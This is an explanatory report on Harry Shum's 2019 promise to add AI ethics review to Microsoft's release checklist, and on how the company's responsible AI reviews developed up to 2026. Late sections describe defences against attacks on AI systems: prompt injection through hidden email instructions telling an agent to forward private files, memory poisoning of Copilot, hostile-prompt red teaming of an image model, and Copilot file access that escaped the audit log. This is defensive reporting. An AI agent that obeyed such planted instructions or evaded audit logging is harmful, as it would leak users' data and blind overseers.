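# Harry Shum's promise to put AI ethics review on Microsoft's product release checklist

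## What did Harry Shum promise, and when?

Harry Shum is a computer scientist who led artificial intelligence and research at Microsoft in the late 2010s. On 25 March 2019, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he said the company would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to its release checklist, the audits a Microsoft product must pass before it reaches customers. The checklist already had audits for privacy, security and accessibility (whether people with disabilities can use the product). The ethics review would check for harm an AI product might do. Microsoft now uses the term "responsible AI review".

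### Shum's post at Microsoft

Shum joined Microsoft Research in 1996, helped set up its Beijing laboratory two years later, and ran product development for the Bing search engine from 2007 to 2013. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, created an AI and Research group in 2016, and Shum led it as executive vice president. GeekWire reported that the group grew 60 percent in its first year, from 5,000 people to 8,000. The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2018 profile, *Dr Heung-Yeung (Harry) Shum FREng*, describes him as responsible for the company's overall AI strategy, Microsoft Research, and AI product groups including Bing and the digital assistant Cortana.

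Shum therefore had direct authority over many, but not all, of Microsoft's AI products when he made the promise. Office, Windows and the cloud business had their own engineering divisions when Nadella set up Shum's group, and a company-wide release requirement would have to bind those divisions too.

Shum did not stay at Microsoft long enough to see the promise through. In November 2019, less than eight months after the talk, Microsoft announced that Shum would leave on 1 February 2020 and that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, would take over Shum's duties at once. Bloomberg News' *Microsoft's head of AI and research to leave the company* gives the same date and adds that Shum would then advise Nadella and Bill Gates. Integral Conversation's *Harry Shum*, a speaker biography from 2022, instead gives 1 March 2020 as the end of Shum's time in the post. The February date was announced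 in advance, so the formal departure may have slipped by a month. Tsinghua University's *Engineering Responsible AI*, the notice for a lecture on 5 March 2020, already lists Shum as a former executive vice president. The exact date matters little for the promise, because Shum's authority had passed to Scott in November.

### The talk of 25 March 2019

Shum spoke at EmTech Digital, an annual digital technology conference run by the magazine MIT Technology Review, which also published the fullest report of the talk. He argued that the industry now needed "to engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology", and that it had already failed to foresee both flaws in AI and troubling uses of it.

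MIT Technology Review followed that remark with examples. Face recognition software had done badly at identifying dark-skinned faces. China had paired such software with surveillance cameras to monitor its Uighur Muslim minority and to shame alleged debtors and jaywalkers on billboards. An Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and IBM's Watson had reportedly recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. The magazine gave this list in the reporter's own voice, and Thorp-Lancaster's *Microsoft AI chief warns of coming AI challenges and ethics risks* also credited it to the magazine, though people often repeat it as Shum's. Shum may have named some of these cases on stage or none of them. The magazine did attribute the general admission of failure to him.

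Shum then turned to AI that imitates people, which was getting better at reading emotions, holding sophisticated conversations and producing stories, poetry, songs and paintings that people could hardly tell from human work. Shum warned that people could use these abilities to fake recordings, pictures and videos with less effort and pass them around, which would worsen the internet's problems with propaganda and misinformation. Alan Boyle's GeekWire story *Microsoft will be adding AI ethics to its standard checklist* (2019) also reported a warning about deeper intrusions into personal privacy.

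Microsoft had already added altered photographs to its databases, with a wider variety of skin colours, eyebrows and lighting conditions, to improve its face recognition tools. It had also set up an AI ethics committee and joined industry groups such as the Partnership on AI, which it co-founded to discuss how to design and use AI responsibly. The promised addition to the release checklist came next in this series of steps, and was the only one Microsoft had not yet taken.

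According to MIT Technology Review, Shum also acknowledged that self-regulation would not be enough. This is the magazine's paraphrase, and his closest quoted words are milder. He called these "hard problems that can't be solved with technology alone" and asked for cooperation across academia and industry, and for efforts to teach consumers where the content they see comes from. He did not mention government in either request. The magazine then raised the case for regulation itself, citing the AI Now Institute at New York University, which had called for stronger government oversight the previous December. Still, the paraphrase is plausible, since Shum had argued for new laws in print a year earlier.

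Shum was not offering the new ethics review as a way to rule out military customers. A group of Microsoft employees had recently petitioned the company to end a contract to supply augmented reality technology to the military, and Nadella had refused. When pressed on the subject in the question session, Shum said, "We absolutely will offer our technology to the U.S. government and the military", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's big challenge* (2019).

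### How the reports fix the date

Some later accounts mistakenly date the remark to 2018. The mistake is easy to make because MIT Technology Review's report gives the day of the talk only as "Monday", and the publication's conference the year before, held on 26–27 March 2018, also began on a Monday.

Other evidence shows that Shum spoke on Monday 25 March 2019. Boyle wrote in *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist*, posted on 25 March 2019, that Shum had spoken "today". MIT Technology Review (2019) had announced three weeks earlier that the conference would take place on 25 and 26 March at the St. Regis hotel in San Francisco, and SF Station listed Shum among the speakers for those dates. SiliconANGLE's article of Tuesday 26 March put the talk on Monday. The magazine's report also dates the Uber death to "last year", which places the report in 2019 because the crash happened in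 early 2018.

### What Shum said and what the reporters wrote

Boyle's story and MIT Technology Review's both quote only four words of the promise, "one day very soon". The rest is the reporters' wording. The magazine wrote of a review step joining the "standard checklist" of audits that "must occur" before new products come out, and Boyle wrote of a "standard checklist of audits" that precede the release of new products. The shared phrase suggests that either Shum said something very like it or one reporter had read the other's story, so the two stories may not be fully independent evidence.

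This matters for anyone who wants to hold Microsoft to the promise. Shum himself gave the timing, but the idea that the review would be compulsory depends on the magazine's "must" and on the comparison both reporters make with privacy, security and accessibility. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on any single word, because even the direct quotations differ slightly. SiliconANGLE quotes Shum as wanting to engineer "social responsibility" into the technology, while the other two have "responsibility".

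### What Shum had said in 2018

Shum's best-known statement on the subject before the talk is the foreword to Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book on AI and society. He wrote the foreword with Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer. They mainly compared AI law to privacy law. In 1998, they wrote, a full-time privacy lawyer was hard to find, but twenty years later the profession's leading association had over 20,000 members in 83 countries. They expected AI law to develop in the same way. People would first agree on principles, then work out best practices for following them, and governments would then be in a better position to write rules. They guessed that this would take more than a couple of years and less than two decades.

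They proposed six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They said that society would also need "a new generation of laws", and called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that principles and best practices would suffice without law. This is a stronger statement of the position in the 2019 admission about self-regulation.

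The foreword doesn't promise a review before release. The book comes closest in its pages on accountability, but they don't describe an audit that every product goes through. Microsoft wrote there that internal review boards can give oversight and guidance, including on "particularly important questions" about developing and deploying AI systems. It then introduced its own Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI and ethics in engineering and research.

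Shum also did not mention product reviews in his speech to computer science graduates at the University of Washington in June 2018. GeekWire published the transcript, in which he names bias as the chief worry about AI, ahead of lost jobs or robots taking over. Qian (2018) reported in *Microsoft to Build AI Lab in Shanghai* that at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that September, Shum asked that AI designers have the right tools and the proper awareness.

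Two interviews from the same Shanghai conference come much closer to the promise. Xu (2018), in *Microsoft*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, quoted Shum as saying that Microsoft "would hope in the near future" to "go through the ethics board review" before it shipped "any kind of product or service". A few days later, Zhao and Li (2018), in *China, US to Rule AI Business, Microsoft Smart Lab Chief Says*, paraphrased him as saying that the company's ethics committee aimed to evaluate the safety of every product and service before launch.

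The core of the idea was therefore public six months before EmTech Digital, but none of these 2018 statements mentions a checklist or groups the review with privacy, security and accessibility. In September 2018, Shum expressed a hope that products would go before an ethics board. By March 2019, the review had become something Microsoft "will" do, as an item in a routine that product teams already followed. The earlier version was more specific in that it named the reviewing body. It was arguably also broader, covering "any kind of product or service" where the 2019 reports have "new products".

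### What it means to be on the checklist

A release checklist turns a general aim into a task with a deadline. A company can want secure software for years without any team having to act on it by a set date. Once security is on the checklist, the team cannot ship until it has done the security work and someone has confirmed it.

Security is Microsoft's standard example. The company's Security Development Lifecycle builds security work into each stage of making software, rather than leaving it all to a test at the end. Microsoft says its responsible AI work builds on this process, its Trustworthy Computing initiative and its accessibility work, among other things. Microsoft (2021) likewise said its approach to governing AI borrowed from what had worked when it brought privacy, security and accessibility into its products. These are the company's own accounts of its success, so they are better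 evidence of the model it had in mind than of how well the older checks worked.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because laws already covered privacy and accessibility by 2019. In *The Future Computed*, Microsoft called its preparations for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation its largest engineering effort ever to comply with regulation, and it listed American and European laws that require accessible technology. A team that skipped those checks could put the company in breach of the law. Smith and Shum noted that some laws already applied to AI, but they did not think AI law yet existed as a distinct field. Much of an AI ethics review would therefore depend on the company's willingness to enforce it.

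### What would count as keeping the promise

Read with the comparison in mind, the promise has four parts that evidence can confirm or refute.

- Microsoft has an AI ethics review, meaning a defined procedure for examining a product's possible harms. A committee that gives advice when a team happens to ask for it would fall short.
- The review is a standard requirement. Product teams have to go through it in the way they have to go through a privacy or security audit.
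- It covers new AI products generally. A review only for products that someone has already marked as troublesome would be a narrower thing than the reports describe.
- It comes before release, while the company can still change the product or hold it back.

"One day very soon" sets no deadline, so when the review would count as late is a matter of judgement. A wait of a year or two would easily fit the phrase, but a decade would not.

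Shum left more than the timing open. The reports do not record the criteria or who would decide, whether the product team, the ethics committee of the 2018 interviews, or some new office. The six principles are the obvious candidates for criteria, but someone would have to translate words like "fair" and "inclusive" into requirements before an engineer could tell what result is good enough to ship.

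It is also unclear whether the review could stop a launch. An audit that "must occur" before release may end in a refusal, or in recommendations that the team is free to ignore. Google's Kent Walker, speaking at the same conference a day later, gave an example of a refusal, describing a decision to release lip-reading technology but not face recognition tools. The reports of Shum's talk include no such example from Microsoft.

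As far as the reports show, Shum also did not say whether Microsoft would publish the results. A private review can be strict, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it is, that teams cannot avoid it, and that it happens before the product ships.

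## How did AI review become a requirement at Microsoft?

When Shum made the promise, Microsoft was already reviewing some uses of AI through a process its Aether Committee had started in 2017. The company gave that work to a permanent office in 2019, and by 2022 its written rules called for an assessment of every AI system it built. Nearly all the evidence for this history comes from Microsoft or its staff.

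### The Aether Committee

Accounts differ on who founded the committee and when. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft research director who chaired it, founded it with Brad Smith in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, credits Shum and Smith. Davenport (2019), in *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, names Horvitz and Smith but dates the founding to 2017, and Microsoft has also given 2017 as the launch date.

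The dates may not conflict. The page on Horvitz's site gives 2017 as the committee's first year, so the company could have created it late in 2016. The accounts may differ on who founded it because Shum led the research organisation where Horvitz worked. If Nadella was right, Shum helped create the body that designed Microsoft's first AI review, at least a year before EmTech Digital.

The committee's job was to recommend policies and practices to Microsoft's leaders. It did much of this through working groups. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) lists groups on sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining AI recommendations, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice.

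The group on sensitive uses mattered most for the later rules. In 2017 it proposed criteria for picking out AI applications that needed a closer look before deployment. A new product or service counts as a Sensitive Use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury
- harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, employment, healthcare or housing
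- restricting someone's human rights, such as privacy, free expression or freedom from discrimination.

An application that met one of these criteria went to a review committee, which compared it with earlier cases, advised the product team and could hold the application back. The hardest cases went to the full Aether Committee. Some reached Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs. The criteria covered Microsoft's own products as well as its customers' projects, but an AI product that met none of them could ship without this review.

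### Horvitz's statement of April 2018

On 9 April 2018, almost a year before Shum's talk, Horvitz described the effect of the reviews at a conference on AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He said that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off". In other sales, he said, Microsoft had written limits into the terms of use, including a ban on using the technology for face recognition.

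The statement is hard to check because Horvitz did not name the customers or the applications. When GeekWire asked about it, Microsoft replied with a general description of the committee's purpose. CIO Dive, in a story it later clarified, wrote that the sales were to potential customers, so "cut off" probably means Microsoft turned down new business. It may not have ended any existing contracts.

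Still, Horvitz's statement is good evidence that Microsoft had some form of AI review before Shum promised one, but it was about what customers might do with Microsoft's technology. That kind of review can stop a sale while the product stays on the market for everyone else. Shum promised to check the products themselves, and to check new products in general.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one customer case in more detail. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's working group decided against the traffic-stop use because the technology was too immature to prevent harm from mistaken matches, and the customer dropped the idea. The prison uses could go ahead as a trial, with conditions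 that included human control and staff training.

Microsoft has also said that it turned down a California police department that wanted live face recognition on body and dashboard cameras, and that it set that limit as early as 2018. The two accounts may describe the same case.

### The changes of 2019

In 2019 Microsoft formed the Office of Responsible AI with the Aether Committee's help. The office took over Sensitive Uses review, and Aether focused on advising about new and difficult questions. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, came to lead the office.

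The office could set rules for the whole company, while Aether could only recommend them. It also prepared staff and customers to follow the rules, and worked on public policy. Between July 2019 and January 2021, Microsoft processed more than 200 Sensitive Uses reviews. The pace increased from March 2020, as teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against Covid-19.

Microsoft issued the first Responsible AI Standard to its staff in autumn 2019. This version was more a trial than a company-wide requirement. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tested it in phases. They liked its examples of how problems could arise, but sometimes struggled with its open-ended questions. They asked for concrete requirements, more tools and templates, and a better fit with how they already built software.

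Microsoft used a "hub-and-spoke" governance model borrowed from its privacy, security and accessibility work, Crampton wrote in a 2021 account for the company. The hub was Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering group that built tools for following the rules. The spokes included "Responsible AI Champs", employees in engineering and sales teams who spotted problems and helped colleagues assess them. Microsoft also put more than 145,000 employees through a compulsory introductory course in 2020.

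The office and the first Standard appeared within months of Shum's talk, but none of the accounts of these changes, or of the later ones in 2022 and 2023, names his remark as a cause. Crampton's account does not mention Shum, and according to the page on Horvitz's site, the Aether Committee helped create the office. Shum may have been describing plans that were already under way.

### What the 2022 Standard required

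According to Microsoft, a core group of more than 30 people, including researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote the second version of the Standard. They drew partly on a failure in products already shipped. When it published the new version in June, Microsoft (2022) cited a March 2020 study that found speech-to-text tools across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. The company concluded that its pre-release testing had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak.

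The second Standard, which Microsoft (2022) released in full, has 17 goals grouped under the company's six AI principles. Three of the goals direct teams to Microsoft's existing privacy, security and accessibility rules, so the three older audits became part of the Standard. Another five, under accountability, apply to every AI system and contain the basic review process as it stood before Microsoft redesigned the Standard in 2025–26.

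The process starts with an impact assessment, which a team must complete on a form from the Office of Responsible AI. The team must do this early in development, typically while deciding what the product is for, and reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must then update it at least once a year, whenever the team adds a new intended use, and before the system moves to a new release stage. The last requirement links the assessment to product release, the stage at which Shum had promised an ethics review.

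The Standard lets each part of the company choose who approves an assessment through its own compliance process. The assessment form, which Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Standard, requires at minimum that the team's PM (product or program manager) verify that the assessment is complete. A division could demand much more, but the Standard allows approval by someone close to the product, and confirming that a form is complete is a weaker test than judging whether the product should ship.

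Next, the team must look for uses that need closer oversight. It first checks the system against a list of Restricted Uses, which Microsoft allows only under specific limits, if at all. It then checks the system against the three Sensitive Use triggers. If the system meets any of them, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the central review. The team must repeat both checks at least once a year.

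The triggers on the form are somewhat broader than the criteria on Horvitz's site, which required a significant probability of harm. On the form, it is enough that the system's use or misuse "could" have one of the listed effects. Microsoft (2022) released a guide at the same time as the form, with a made-up example of software that predicts how long hospital patients will stay. The team in the example lists five possible uses and misuses, from allocating beds to tampering with nurses' shifts, and classes all five as Sensitive Uses.

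The other accountability goals cover fitness for purpose, data suitability, and human oversight. The team must produce evidence that the system solves the intended problem. The team must also define what data the system needs and check its data sets against that definition. It must name the people who will oversee the system and make sure they can understand when and how to override it. For fitness and oversight, the team must set "Responsible Release Criteria", which are results the system should reach before release, and test for them.

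A system that misses its criteria is not automatically blocked from release. If people cannot oversee it as well as planned, for example, the team must consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. For a Sensitive Use, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. If a Sensitive Use calls for stricter quality controls than the system's ordinary uses do and the system falls short, the office makes the final decision on how to proceed.

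### An invented example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants. This example is invented but follows the 2022 form and rules.

The team fills in the form before it starts building the tool. It describes one intended use, which is helping recruiters at large companies decide whom to interview based on the ranking. It also lists the people the tool would affect, with possible benefits and harms for each. Recruiters would save time. Applicants might hear back sooner, but a good candidate with a low ranking might never get an interview. Under unsupported uses, the team writes that employers should not let the tool reject people automatically.

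Because the tool would affect access to jobs, an extra fairness goal requires the team to identify groups the tool might disadvantage. Microsoft's guide warns that a system trained on past hiring data to scan résumés tends to favour men, so the team lists women first. It also adds older applicants.

The team then reaches the Sensitive Use triggers. The first one includes employment, so the answer is yes. It would be yes even if a recruiter always made the final decision, because the tool could still affect someone's chance of a job. The team reports the project to the Office of Responsible AI straight away, as the guide advises.

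According to Microsoft's training page, a Responsible AI Champ would next work with the office and the team to gather the facts and look for guidance from similar cases. If there isn't any, the case goes to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group, and it can then go to the full committee. Senior leaders decide cases that are both new and high in impact. In this example, the working group could support the project on the condition that recruiters can see every application and the contract forbids automatic rejection, or it could advise the team to drop the tool.

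After getting its approvals, the team builds a first version and tests it for fairness. The Standard requires a limit on the difference between groups, but the team chooses the number. Say the team sets the limit at 5 percentage points. In the test, the tool recommends 30 percent of the men for interview and 22 percent of the women, a gap of 8 points. The team must reconsider the training data and the design to try to shrink the gap. If a gap remains, the team must record any factors that justify it and publish the information for customers.

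The team updates the impact assessment before a limited preview and again before general release. If the team later agrees to support a university's request to use the tool for admissions, it must update the assessment again because admissions is a new intended use.

### Generative AI and the 2023 pledge

In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), teams must identify, measure and manage the risks of a generative product before deployment and throughout its development. The work still begins with an impact assessment. Teams that use an existing model must also study the available information about its abilities and limits.

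The bigger change was a review before release. Once a team has finished its own analysis, senior experts review its tests and safeguards and can impose further requirements before launch. Microsoft describes this review as part of its release process for generative products in general, so it extends beyond Sensitive Uses. By May 2024 the company had also added steps from the Responsible AI Standard to its Security Development Lifecycle, which applies to all its products. Of the changes in this period, this one most resembles Shum's idea of placing AI review beside security in a routine that teams already followed.

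Central reviewers were also getting busier. The Sensitive Uses team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI.

The most advanced models went through a separate review. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described a joint board with OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models. The board's processes dated from 2021, and it had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the products built on them. Microsoft also described a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions, chaired by Brad Smith and Shum's successor, Kevin Scott.

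In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In its own version of the commitments, Microsoft (2023) pledged that experts independent of the product team would red team every high-risk system before deployment, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The 2022 Standard had only recommended red teaming, and only to test for one kind of harm, stereotyping and demeaning content.

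The testers could be Microsoft employees. Later in 2023, the company said it was putting processes in place for its own AI Red Team, set up in 2018, to test all high-risk generative products. It promised outside testers only for new, highly capable models that it might train itself. For OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's cloud service, it would refer customers to OpenAI's published results. Microsoft also decided which products were high-risk, and it promised to share summaries of the tests with "key stakeholders as appropriate", without committing to publish them.

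## How does the review work in 2026?

In 2026, a Microsoft team that wants to release an AI system registers it in an internal tool and answers a few factual questions. The team then documents the system's data, possible harms and safeguards for a release assessment. Central experts also review systems that use generative AI or count as a Sensitive Use. Microsoft has redesigned the Responsible AI Standard behind these steps. The company also puts more weight on monitoring systems after release, mainly because of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on a user's behalf. Almost all the evidence for this account comes from Microsoft.

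### From registration to release

Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated page about the company's internal IT division, Microsoft Digital, describes the steps most fully. The division had more than 80 AI projects under way, including an agent that answers employees' questions about daily menus at company restaurants. The account of that agent's review below follows the steps Microsoft describes, but its details are invented.

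The team registers the agent while still designing it. Team members enter a title and description, their division, whether the project will use internal or external resources, and the Responsible AI Champion who should review it. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements.

Microsoft recently rewrote its rules for setting a system's risk level, according to its 2026 transparency report. Employees across the company now answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and the tool automatically sends them to the requirements that apply. The menu team might answer that its agent uses generative AI and that only employees will use it.

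The report does not list the questions, but Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes one group, about whether a system might involve a practice that the European Union's AI Act bans, such as social scoring.

People who are not experts in AI risk can more easily answer a factual question, such as whether their product generates text, than judge whether it is high-risk. However, a wrong answer could lead to too light a review of a risky system. Microsoft says it added quality control to make sure that release assessments suit the systems, but it does not explain how the checks work or how often they find a mistake.

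The release assessment is much more thorough than the registration. The team documents the kinds and amount of data the system will use, the harms it could cause, and the planned safeguards. The menu agent, for example, could tell someone with a nut allergy that a dish is safe when it isn't. The team might restrict the agent to the kitchen's own ingredient lists and have it tell people with allergies to check with staff. The agent might even count as a Sensitive Use, despite seeming minor, because a wrong answer could seriously injure someone.

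Responsible AI Champions review the impact assessments. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams join the release assessment if a project is sensitive or includes generative AI. They would help assess the menu agent because it is generative, whether or not anyone thought of the allergy problem. A conventional program that predicts how many lunches to cook would probably stay with reviewers in its own division. A project can go live once it meets all its requirements and passes its reviews.

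### Which steps are mandatory

Microsoft's step-by-step description covers only Microsoft Digital, but the tool is for the whole company. Microsoft launched the tool in 2024 to bring the Standard's requirements into one workflow. That September, Microsoft added a dashboard to track how many teams across the company had started using it and completed their requirements.

Microsoft calls the tool "a mandatory part" of its assessment process, but says the Office of Responsible AI determined that every AI initiative "should" undergo an impact assessment. The 2022 Standard had already made these assessments compulsory for every AI system, so "should" may just be imprecise wording.

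Teams must still report Sensitive Uses, as Microsoft confirmed in its voluntary submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks.

The expert review of generative AI also extends beyond the IT division. However, no account as detailed as Microsoft Digital's describes how the divisions behind Windows, Office or the cloud business handle the steps between registration and release.

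### The redesigned Standard

By 2025 Microsoft had supplemented the 2022 Standard with its generative AI requirements and with guidance on subjects such as agents and long-term memory. The redesign gives these additions a place in the Standard. It also separates three kinds of technology:

- **Models**, such as MAI-Image-2, which turns written descriptions into images.
- **Platform services**, such as Foundry Agent Service, which developers use to build and run their own agents.
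- **Applications**, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in the company's office software.

The distinction is useful because the same model can carry different risks in different places. The developers of an image model can remove harmful pictures from its training data. The team that puts the model into a consumer product can't do that, but it can control what users may ask for and check each picture before showing it to them.

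Each kind of technology has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses need extra assessment. Teams then identify the risks, test for them and reduce them. Microsoft takes these three steps, known as "map, measure and manage", from a risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

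Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. One set covers open-ended conversations in which a system remembers and adapts to the user. For these systems, teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human. They must also set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

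Agents fall under scenario requirements because they can appear in any of the three groups. A model can be built to operate a computer, a platform can help customers create agents, and an application can include an agent that sends email. Keeping the rules for agents separate lets Microsoft update them without rewriting the requirements for every other system.

The new Standard also has a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies for its employees or outside users. Teams cannot deploy these applications for a use in a restricted category, and any Sensitive Use must go to review. Where appropriate, teams record any remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Shum's promise, as reported, was about Microsoft's own new products.

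Microsoft says more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped with the redesign. It also reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The 2026 report explains the new structure but not the individual requirements, so it doesn't show whether some of the weaker rules from 2022 survive, such as the one that let each part of the company choose who approves an impact assessment.

### How many reviews Microsoft carries out

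Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI cases before release between July 2025 and June 2026. It variously describes this number as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance, reviews of products or features, and releases it assessed. These counts could differ, since a team might submit a case and then drop the idea. One product can also produce several cases as it gains new features, so the figure is not a count of separate products.

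The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, and has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. Nearly 30 percent of the recent cases were custom systems for particular customers. A generative system that is also a Sensitive Use could appear in both the 450 and the 2,500, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

More than 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or other autonomous features in productivity software. A summary elsewhere in the same report gives a 30 percent figure for the 2,500 generative releases instead. The Sensitive Uses version is more likely to be right, since it appears twice and comes with a breakdown of the cases, but both could be true.

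Three of the counts have earlier figures that measure nearly the same thing over twelve months.

| What Microsoft counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases submitted for expert guidance | More than 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025–June 2026) |
| Submissions to the Sensitive Uses team | 300 (2023) | More than 450 (July 2025–June 2026) |
| Operations by the AI Red Team | 67 (2024) | More than 100 (2025) |

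The number of generative cases almost doubled. Microsoft may have released more AI features, or more teams may have started using the tool, so the increase doesn't show that the review became stricter.

The red-teaming figures suggest that most generative releases do not get a full test by Microsoft's central AI Red Team. The team ran roughly one operation for every 25 generative reviews, although the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and one operation may cover several releases. Microsoft reserves the central team for its highest-risk systems, and product teams do their own red teaming with the central team's guidance and tools. In 2023, Microsoft pledged to have independent experts test every high-risk system. The figures are consistent with that pledge only if most releases fall below the high-risk level or other independent testers cover many of them.

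The 2026 report has two larger gaps. Microsoft does not say what share of its AI releases went through review, so the 2,500 cases could be nearly all of its generative releases or only some of them. It also does not say how many releases reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so the totals could be the same whether reviewers approved every case unchanged or sent half of them back.

### A published case: MAI-Image-2

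Published cases show more of what a review involves, though Microsoft chose which ones to publish. The 2026 report has three detailed cases about products Microsoft developed, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists four more. All seven products reached users, so none of the cases shows a refusal.

MAI-Image-2 came out in spring 2026, a few months after MAI-Image-1, and used the same basic safeguards. According to Microsoft, the developers focused on three risks: explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They filtered material such as explicit violence and images of child sexual abuse out of the training data, which made the models less likely to learn to produce it.

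Much of the testing took place on the first model. The developers first ran it without filters and found that hostile prompts could make it produce some harmful images. They then switched on filters that check both the user's prompt and the finished image. Another round of hostile prompts produced some borderline images, so the team added more detectors and tested the model again on a public benchmark.

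A separate child safety check found that the model could add children to a picture when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive to reduce this, and accepted that the change also blocked some harmless images.

For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft manually reviewed more than 2,000 images from private tests. It found a "very small number" that might be harmful, and called these ambiguous. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the reviewers found no pattern in the failures. Microsoft rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

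A check of this size can miss rare failures. If a model produced a seriously harmful image once in 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 2,000 would contain no such image about one time in seven. Microsoft also tested MAI-Image-2 with an automated platform it had built after launching the first model.

Microsoft added more safeguards as the model moved into products. Before a public preview on Foundry, its developer platform, central tests led the team to add filters for requests and images, protections against misuse, and stricter limits on pictures of children. In Bing Image Creator, a consumer product, teams added checks on users' prompts and instructed the model to be cautious. Automated "image judges" also scan the finished pictures for banned content.

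At each release checkpoint, "assessment teams" reviewed the test results and safeguards, and the model went ahead. Microsoft does not say who made the final decision, what result would have stopped the release, or exactly how many images reviewers found potentially harmful. The case is good evidence that testing led to changes before release, but weak evidence about how much power the reviewers had.

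### Why agents need checks after release

An image model does one kind of thing, so testers can try many prompts and look at the results. An agent's behaviour depends much more on its surroundings. Customers can connect it to new tools and data after release, and an agent with memory can change with use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post about the transparency report, argues that organisations must be able to watch their systems and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment".

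If an agent can read a user's email and send replies, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward private files. Reviewers can test the agent against known versions of this attack, but not against a message someone writes six months later.

Microsoft combines review with later controls. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act for users. Reviewers identified attacks that use hidden instructions as one of the main risks, and the team tested for them. Microsoft acknowledges that Cowork can still encounter such attacks, so some safeguards operate every time someone uses it. Cowork can access only the data its user can already access, and it warns the user about suspected attacks.

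Cowork must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This exception weakens the safeguard, since someone who tells Cowork in advance to send an email may not see the text before it goes out. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June after collecting feedback.

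Microsoft also offers controls for agents that its customers build. In June 2026 it announced Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that a system checks while an agent is running. With it, a company could require a check before an agent uses a certain tool or returns an answer. These controls help only if customers set them up well.

### What Microsoft does after release

Microsoft requires product teams to collect feedback after release and deal with the problems users report. Its security staff use automated tools to search the logs of Microsoft 365 Copilot for signs of attack, including attempts to plant false information in the assistant's memory. In 2025, Microsoft wrote plans on 13 topics for responding to serious problems, and staff practise these plans in drills.

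Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The company classed 28 percent of reported cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13 percent as harm that came from AI. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and show only general trends.

Review before release apparently missed one of the reported problems. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot had gone through privacy, security and responsible AI reviews before each release cycle, but outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log, which companies rely on to see who did what. Microsoft had a second set of logs that did record the activity. It searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers, and fixed it.

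## Has the review changed what Microsoft releases?

Microsoft's rules and reviews have changed some of what the company sells. In 2022 it withdrew tools that guessed people's emotions from their faces, and it spent months testing a new OpenAI model before building it into the Bing search engine. The Bing chatbot still went wrong in public soon after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft also reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

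### The withdrawal of facial analysis tools

The clearest effect was on tools already on sale. On 21 June 2022, Microsoft published the second Responsible AI Standard and said it would retire several features of Azure Face, a cloud service that other companies can build into their own software. The features inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age and details such as smiles, facial hair and make-up from an image. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers kept it until 30 June 2023, according to Brandon How's *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*.

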